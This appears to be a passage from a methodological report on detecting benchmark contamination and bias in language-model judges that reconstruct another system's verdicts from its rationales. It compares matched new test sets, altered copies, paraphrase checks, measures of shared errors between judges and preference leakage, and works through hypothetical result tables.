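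Balancing the verdicts in a test set keeps a judge from scoring well by favoring one verdict. For one of their experiments, van Nuenen and Sachdeva selected 1,200 original and edited posts, 300 for each of four verdicts that GPT-4.1 had given. A judge that always gave the same verdict would match GPT-4.1 on 25% of them. A reconstruction test can use the same design, provided that it balances the verdicts of the system under test. Balancing the forum's votes instead could leave the system's verdicts very uneven.

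Balancing also makes disputed cases more common. Across the edits to the posts, the models changed only 8.9% of their verdicts that the other party was at fault, but 54.0% of their verdicts that no one was. A balanced set of new posts will therefore probably be harder than an unbalanced set of old ones, so an experimenter comparing new posts with old should balance both sets the same way.

The old and new cases also have to match in form. When the experimenters had a model retell the posts in the third person, 27.3% of the verdicts changed. By comparison, the models gave inconsistent verdicts on about 8% of unedited posts when asked three times. If the old cases are neutral summaries and the new ones are first-person posts, a gap in results between them could come entirely from the narration.

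### How long a recent post stays new

A post from February 2025 is new only to a judge whose training data ends before then. The 2024 posts that Russo and colleagues used were new to their GPT models, but the posts and their votes may well be in the training data of a model released a year or two later. The same applies to posts from early 2025, so an experimenter who switches to a newer judge has to check the dates again.

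Van Nuenen and Sachdeva plan to release the dilemmas with the models' verdicts, which adds another risk. A later judge trained on this release might memorize GPT-4.1's verdicts, including those that differ from the forum's, so disagreement items would not reveal the memorization.

### GSM1K, a commissioned twin

Two projects in 2024 tried to build new test sets that closely matched public ones. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1K to match GSM8K.

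Writers saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps to solve, then wrote a new problem that took the same number. Other people then solved it without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this stage, and 1,375 of those passed a further quality check. The researchers discarded another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

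They also tested how well GSM1K matches GSM8K with people who hadn't written any of the problems. These people picked out the one GSM1K problem among five 21.83% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1K problems. GSM1K is therefore probably no harder for people than GSM8K, and may be slightly easier.

The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on GSM1K than on GSM8K. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to solve such problems so well that it made no difference whether they had seen them before. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that didn't drop, and it seems unlikely that its developer had cleaned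 the training data for that model alone.

If they are right, a judge can score equally well on old and new cases and still have memorised the old ones.

A fall in accuracy does not always come from memorisation, either. Models that gave the GSM8K test questions a higher probability tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1K, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest falls gave the GSM8K questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8K problems but showed almost no fall. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers train on similar problems, or choose the version of a model that scores best on GSM8K. Either practice could raise the GSM8K score even if the model had memorised none of the questions.

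### Retro-holdouts and their four tests

A retro-holdout is a new set that its makers write after a benchmark's release and try to make indistinguishable from it. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, built one for part of TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice benchmark that includes questions about popular misconceptions. They require a new set to pass four tests:

- Models older than the benchmark score about equally well on both sets.
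- The questions are about as similar in meaning across the two sets as within them.
- BERT, after training on labelled examples, can't tell which set a question comes from.
- People can't tell either.

Their set passed, as neither BERT nor people could reliably tell the new questions from the old ones. BERT was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and people picked out the new question among three 31.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. The researchers then tested 20 models, and some scored as much as 16 points lower on the new questions. GPT-4 dropped 11.1 points and Mistral 7B dropped 8.5.

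These gaps are larger than those on GSM1K, and they appear even in leading commercial models. The kind of question may explain some of the difference, because a strong model can calculate the answer to an arithmetic problem it has never seen but can't work out an unfamiliar fact about a misconception in the same way. A forum verdict is probably more like the misconception than the arithmetic problem.

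However, passing the four tests doesn't prove that the sets are equally difficult. Models older than TruthfulQA are weak, and two of the three comparisons with them had margins of error of 7 to 8 points. Haimes and colleagues acknowledge that weak models can hide a difference in difficulty. A primary-school pupil, they note, might score the same on two mathematics exams even if one also contained university questions, because the pupil couldn't solve the harder questions in either. To make the comparison more sensitive, the researchers gave the old models worked examples and several attempts, but they may still have missed some differences.

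Some benchmarks can't have a twin. TruthfulQA selected its adversarial questions by keeping those that a particular version of GPT-3 got wrong. That version is no longer available, so Haimes and colleagues couldn't repeat the selection and left those questions out.

### What later work found about the twins

When Haimes and colleagues applied their tests to the 50 GSM1K problems then public, BERT could distinguish them from GSM8K problems slightly but significantly better than chance, though the people in Zhang and colleagues' test had noticed almost no difference. Fifty problems may not represent the whole set, and a difference in wording doesn't necessarily mean a difference in difficulty. *Excess Separability* therefore treats GSM1K as an approximate match whose quality depends on whether its makers controlled for everything that matters. Since GSM1K seems to be slightly easier for people,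 a mismatch might hide some of the effect of memorization.

The way a model is tested can affect the gap between its scores on old and new cases as much as how closely the cases are matched. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated an earlier study of GSM-Symbolic, which contains altered versions of GSM8K questions. In the earlier study, Gemma-7B scored 50.0% on the originals and 25.6% on the altered versions. In the repetition it scored 48.0% and 47.7%, so the drop nearly disappeared, but Phi-2's drop grew from 11.6 points to 20.3. Before blaming memory for a gap between old and new cases, an experimenter should therefore rerun the judge on both sets and check that the gap remains.

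### Cost, realism and shelf life

| Source of new cases | Cost | Realism | How long the cases stay unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated posts | Low, because the posts and votes already exist | High | Until a judge trains on later web data |
| Synthetic cases | Low per case, once experts have coded the rules | Limited to what the rules cover | Until release, but replacements are cheap |
| Privately written cases | High | Depends on the writers | Until someone releases or leaks them |

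Recent posts are the most realistic choice, since they are the same kind of text as the old posts and real people voted on them. Their main weakness is that they are hard to match to the old posts in difficulty and topic, because an experimenter can only choose among the cases the forum produced.

Synthetic cases give the experimenter much more control, and most of the work is in coding the rules. The new versions of SARA are public, so future models may train on them, but the same program can produce more versions with different numbers. This method works for tax law but not for quarrels between flatmates, because it needs a program that can calculate the answer.

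For cases like that, writing new ones privately is the main alternative to using recent posts. This takes writers and reviewers, and Haimes and colleagues spent a great deal of time on theirs because they chose not to use language models for any of the work. A reconstruction test can save some of this labour. It compares the judge's answer with the system's verdict, so accuracy with the rationale, the no-rationale baseline and the gain don't require gold labels. Only the check on disagreement items does, so the experimenter can label just enough cases for that check.

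An easier way to get a private set is to write all the cases at once and publish only a random part. Haimes and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers do this routinely, compare models' scores on the two parts, and retire the benchmark when a significant gap appears. The two parts match almost perfectly, but the method only helps with future benchmarks, because the makers of existing ones have usually published everything.

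Private cases can also leak during testing. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1K to commercial providers to test their models. They thought the providers were unlikely to train on the questions, but held back a few finished problems in case that happened. If a later model did much better on GSM1K than on those unused problems, a leak would be a likely cause. Experimenters can avoid this risk by running an open judge model on their own computers.

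## What the cases share, and a design that combines their tests

Studies of memory in language models usually give the model no rationale to read, and studies of rationales rarely test for memory. OpenAI's audit found that Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce a patch from its ID, but it did not test how a model with such a memory responds to an argument for a different answer. In the swapped-reference experiment in *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), judges did overrule the text they were given, but ordinary knowledge of Mowgli and volcanoes was enough to explain this.

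### The cases side by side

A judge's answer may come from memory of the item, from task skill or from a habit of giving the usual answer. The table lists what each test rules out and what it leaves open.

| Study | What the judge could have known | Test | Excluded | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poché and colleagues | Public datasets and how to solve them | No explanation, with the classifier right on half the items | Gold labels as the only source of scores above 0.5 | Task skill with shared errors |
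| Lee and colleagues | The true answers | False reference answers | A habit of always rejecting | Memory of the question or general knowledge |
| Windisch | Many of the trial results | Abstracts with reversed results | All three, for nearly all answers | Texts that don't state the result |
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Seven datasets, mostly old and public | Predictions with and without an explanation | All three, as the source of the gain | Memory used in both rounds |
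| Mikhailov and colleagues | Very little, since readers never saw the items | Rationales for wrong verdicts | Memory and task skill | How a model that remembers the items would read |
| OpenAI | Public code | Recall probe | Task skill, in the strongest example | Whether memory raised the score |
| Lan and colleagues | Questions used in training | Altered copies, answered without reasoning | Task skill, if the copies are equally hard | Whether memory matters when there is a rationale |
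| Kordjamshidi and colleagues | Public tax cases | Recognition quiz and new numbers | A habit of picking one position in the quiz | Harder arithmetic |
| Zhang and colleagues (GSM1K) | Public school mathematics | Commissioned new problems | Problems that people find harder | Training on similar problems |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | How such quarrels usually end | Recent forum posts | Memory, for judges with older training data | Task skill and the usual answer |

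The studies by Windisch and by Mikhailov and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the text, because both used texts that pointed away from the answer a well-informed reader would have given.

No published study appears to test both memory and the rationale in verdict reconstruction. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* both compare predictions made with and without an explanation. Kordjamshidi and colleagues compare public cases with new ones, but their models never read another system's rationale. The design below combines these two comparisons.

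### Four conditions

The combined design uses a set of public items and a matched set of new ones. The judge names the system's verdict on every item twice, in separate runs, once from the item alone and once from the item and the rationale. Suppose each set has 400 items and the results are as follows:

| | Public items | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the rationale | 312 (78%) | 248 (62%) |
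| Correct with the rationale | 360 (90%) | 336 (84%) |
| Reconstruction gain | 12 points | 22 points |
| Share of missed items repaired (normalised gain) | 48 of 88 (55%) | 88 of 152 (58%) |

An experimenter who reported only the score with the rationale would conclude that the rationales for the public items were clearer. One who reported only the gain would conclude the opposite. The last row suggests that the rationales were about equally useful in both sets, and that the judge simply had fewer mistakes left to correct on the public items. (These are net figures. If the rationales corrected 55 answers and spoiled 7, the table would still say 48.)

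The two baselines differ by 16 points. For independent samples, the standard error of that difference is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 400 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 400) ≈ 0.032

so the 95% interval extends about 6 points either way, from roughly 10 to 22 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. The normalised gains are much less certain because they depend on only 88 and 152 missed items. If no answers were spoiled, the interval for their difference is about 13 points either way, which leaves room for the rationales to have been noticeably better in one set.

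The 16 points measure contamination only if the sets are matched, and the four scores can't show whether they are. Suppose the judge remembers the verdict on 42% of the public items and treats the others like new ones. Its expected scores on the public set are

Without the rationale: 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.62 = 78%

With the rationale: 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.84 = 91%

These are almost exactly the scores in the table. But a judge with no memory of the items would have the same expected scores in all four conditions if 42% of the public cases were so one-sided that it always got them right.

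A judge may also gain little from rationales because they are uninformative. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested models' explanations of their own unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Five simulators, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted the behaviour no better with the untrained models' explanations than without them. If a judge gains nothing on either the public or the new items, uninformative rationales are a possible cause. Prior knowledge of the public items is the more likely cause if the judge gains a lot on the new items and nothing on the public ones.

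### Adding disagreement items

The overall scores can hide what happens when the system is wrong. Suppose the system's verdict differs from the gold label on 60 items in each set, and the same results divide like this:

| | Public, without rationale | Public, with rationale | New, without rationale | New, with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 items | 78% | 90% | 62% | 84% |
| 340 agreement items | 90% | 99% | 69% | 86% |
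| 60 disagreement items | 10% | 40% | 25% | 75% |

The public set still has the higher overall score, but the judge recovers only 40% of the system's wrong verdicts there, compared with 75% in the new set. If the rationales are equally clear in both sets, the judge must be giving its own answer more often on the public items.

With 60 items in each group, the interval for this 35-point difference extends about 17 points either way. A 10-point difference would be indistinguishable from noise, which is a good reason to include extra errors, as Poché and colleagues advise. The experimenter should then report agreement and disagreement items separately, because the overall score will depend on how many errors they included.

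Even a difference of 35 points doesn't prove that the judge remembers the gold labels. A judge might also resist a wrong verdict because the case is obvious. If the public set has a larger share of obvious cases, the judge will resist more often there even if it has never seen any of them.

### Adding altered copies

Altered copies of both the public and the new items, with new rationales from the system, can distinguish remembered verdicts from obvious ones. An obvious case should remain fairly easy after its facts change, so a judge that solves it will switch to the new verdict. A judge that remembers the old verdict may repeat it, but only on the public items.

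Running the altered copies with and without the rationale also shows whether a memory affects the reconstruction score:

| Altered copies on which the judge names the old verdict | Public | New |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rationale | 30% | 12% |
| With the rationale, if memory persists | 22% | 5% |
| With the rationale, if the rationale corrects it | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, the judge is contaminated, but the contamination no longer matters once the judge has read the rationale. An experimenter could then trust the score with the rationale, but the baseline would still be too high, so the gain would be too low.

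Paraphrases are easier to write, but the evidence on how well they expose memorisation is mixed. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text that contained up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The heavily contaminated models did very well on the original problems, but the largest model solved at most 0.04% of them when they were either reworded or given new numbers. A paraphrase test would have exposed all of the memorisation there, but in the experiments of Lan and colleagues, more than half of the advantage survived rewording.

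The difference may come from the models. The largest one that Schaeffer and colleagues trained had 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems when its training data was clean, so it could rely only on the exact wording. It also had to reproduce a whole solution, and this kind of recall was easily disrupted. With 1,000 copies in the training data, choosing words more randomly (a temperature of 1 instead of 0) reduced the score by a factor of 40. A remembered verdict is only a word or two, and a modern judge understands paraphrases, so the judge is probably more like the models Lan and colleagues used.

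Results from Kordjamshidi and colleagues also suggest that stable scores on paraphrases are weak evidence against memory. When they reworded the SARA cases that need no arithmetic, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy went from 92% to 89% and GPT-5.2's from 86% to 92%, although both models had often picked out the original SARA text in the quiz.

If the judge sees only the rationale, the experimenter can also test whether it recognises the case from names. For questions about court decisions, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) replaces case names and citations with fictitious ones, removes the cited case's citation, or shows the model only that citation. *Commit or Abstain?* notes that such changes can't show whether a model saw the data, only whether its answers depend on recognising the case. Some of its models lost only 0.5 to 2.2 points when the names were fictitious. If replacing names made a reconstruction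 judge lose 15 points on public items and none on new ones, that would be a much clearer sign of contamination.

### What would show that the judge ignored the rationale

A judge has ignored the rationale if it gives the same answer no matter which verdict the rationale supports. The experimenter can test this by showing the judge two rationales for each item in separate runs, one supporting each verdict. As when two systems give opposite verdicts, a judge that ignores the rationales will score 50% in a yes-or-no task.

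Models sometimes change their answers even when the prompt stays the same, so the experimenter should also run the same prompt twice. If the judge changes 4% of its answers when the prompt is repeated and 4% when the rationale argues for the opposite verdict, the rationale has had no visible effect. If it changes 80% of its answers when the rationale argues for the opposite verdict, it is mostly following the rationale.

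A zero gain is weaker evidence, because newly correct and newly wrong answers can cancel out. A low score on disagreement items is also weaker evidence, because the rationales for wrong verdicts may be confusing.

Reversing the text does change some judges' verdicts. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) studies judges that decide whether an AI agent has passed the right values to a software tool. The judges are given a reference text that names the correct value. The experimenters replaced that value with a wrong one and left the rest of the text unchanged. On two benchmarks, all four judges followed the change, accepting correct values 15 to 57 points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often.

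This seems to contradict the results of Lee and colleagues, but the right value in a tool call depends on the particular exchange, so a judge is unlikely to have a firm belief about it in advance. The wrong values on these two benchmarks were also mistakes that real models had made. The judges behaved differently on a third benchmark, where the experimenters produced the wrong values by rule. Even without a reference, the judges had accepted at most 11% of those values, which suggests that the errors were easy to spot.

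A judge may also improve without using a rationale's content. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges with several kinds of explanation, including vacuous ones that offered no support for the answer. One judge, Luna, became better at telling right answers from wrong ones with both real and vacuous explanations. Its sensitivity (d′) rose by between 0.22 and 0.50 with three kinds of real explanation and by 0.29 with the vacuous kind, but fell by 0.18 with mismatched explanations. Perhaps the extra text made the judge process the question more carefully.

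Under the four conditions, such an improvement would count as part of the reconstruction gain. A vacuous rationale of about the same length is a better baseline for this purpose. For the post about the lamp, it might read, "The quarrel involves several considerations, and the verdict reflects all of them."

These checks show whether the judge used the rationale, but not why it didn't. If it ignores the rationales for both public and new items, the cause is probably the prompt, the judge or the rationales. If it ignores them only for public items, and keeps the old verdict on altered copies of those items, memory is the best explanation.

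### Why several judges are a weak safeguard

A panel of judges can outvote one that remembers the answers only if the judges remember different items. Suppose each of three judges overrules the rationale on 20% of the disagreement items because of a remembered label. If these memories are independent, at least two judges will overrule it on about 10% of the items, so a majority vote roughly halves the error rate. If all three remember the same items, they will unanimously overrule it on the full 20%.

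Shared memories are plausible because developers collect much of their data from the same public websites. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure dependence between models from their errors. It looks for shared failures beyond what the difficulty of each question would predict, because any two good models will agree on correct answers, and failing together on hard questions is only weak evidence of dependence.

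For models i and j and T questions, their Behavioral Entanglement Index is

BEI = (1/T) Σ aₜʷ (Yᵢₜ Yⱼₜ − pᵢₜ pⱼₜ)

Y is 1 if the model got question t wrong and 0 otherwise, and p is the expected probability of an error on a question of this difficulty. The weight a is the proportion of the other models that answered correctly, and w determines how much easy questions count. If two models are each expected to fail 10% of a group of easy questions, and their errors are independent, they should fail together on 1%. If they fail together on 6%, the excess before weighting is 5 percentage points.

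A companion measure, Cumulative Information Gain (CIG), tests whether two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong option more often than that option's general appeal would predict. It can't be used when the only verdicts are "at fault" and "not at fault", because there is only one wrong verdict, so two wrong judges always agree and CIG is always zero. It could be used with the five verdicts of van Nuenen and Sachdeva.

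Kuai and colleagues applied both measures to 18 models from six families, using 1,000 biology and psychology questions. They found dependence within and between families, including among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This agrees with what Kim and colleagues found for models from different companies.

Three of the models then judged answers to law and business questions. Judges tended to approve more wrong answers from models whose errors they shared. The rank correlation was 0.51 for BEI and 0.52 for CIG, and about 0.45 for both in a repeat of the test on mathematics. However, the BEI result depends on the weight given to easy questions. With no extra weight (w = 0), the correlation fell to 0.29 on law and business and 0.03 on mathematics.

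Adjusting for dependence also helped less than the headline suggests, because nearly all of the 3.5-point improvement came from giving more weight to accurate judges. A majority vote of the three judges was right 84.7% of the time. Weighting by accuracy raised the figure to 88.1%, and also reducing the weight of dependent judges raised it to 88.2%.

Kuai and colleagues acknowledge that the framework can't identify the cause of the dependence. Models may share errors because they had common training data, because one learned from another's output, or because some questions mislead them all. Comparing the public and new sets can narrow this down. If judges make the same errors much more often on public disagreement items than on matched new ones, shared memory of the public items is a likely reason, because shared skills and habits should affect both sets. One judge whose training data predates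 the items may therefore be more useful than two additional recent ones, if it can follow the rationales.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a system because the two are related, even if the judge has never seen the test items. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied cases where one language model writes the training data for another and then judges that model's output. The trained model, called the student, picks up the judge's style, and the judge prefers that style.

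In preference leakage, unlike contamination, the relevant training data is the student's, not the judge's, and it doesn't have to contain any test items. The judge may be the model that generated this data, a descendant or ancestor of that model, or another model in the same family.

The experimenters had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students' responses in pairs. The preference leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of that rate and another judge's rate for the same student. If a judge gives its student a win rate of 62% and the other judge gives it 38%, the average is 50% and the score is 24% (12/50).

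For students based on Mistral-7B, the scores for GPT-4o and Gemini depended on how closely the judge was related to the source of the training data:

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data written by a model that had learned from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

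The effect was close to zero (−0.1%) between GPT-4o and Llama, even though each model judged a student trained on that model's answers.

The judges seem to favour their students without recognising them. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' responses, they did about as well as guessing. A BERT classifier trained to tell which of three students had written a response was right 82.4% of the time, so the text did contain traces of its source. With Gemini 2.0 as the judge, rewriting the responses to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%.

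These figures measure a preference for one response over another. A reconstruction judge has to name a verdict, so a preference for a rationale's style may matter less. The greater risk is that a system trained on the judge's output also learns to reach the judge's verdicts. The judge could then match the system by giving the verdict it would reach without the rationale, including on some disagreement items.

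New items wouldn't reveal this problem, because the judge and the system would agree on them too, leaving no gap between the baselines for old and new items. An experimenter can check for it by repeating the no-rationale runs with an equally capable judge that has no known connection to the system. If the related judge matches many more of the system's wrong verdicts on new items than the unrelated judge does, the relationship is a more likely cause than memory of the benchmark.
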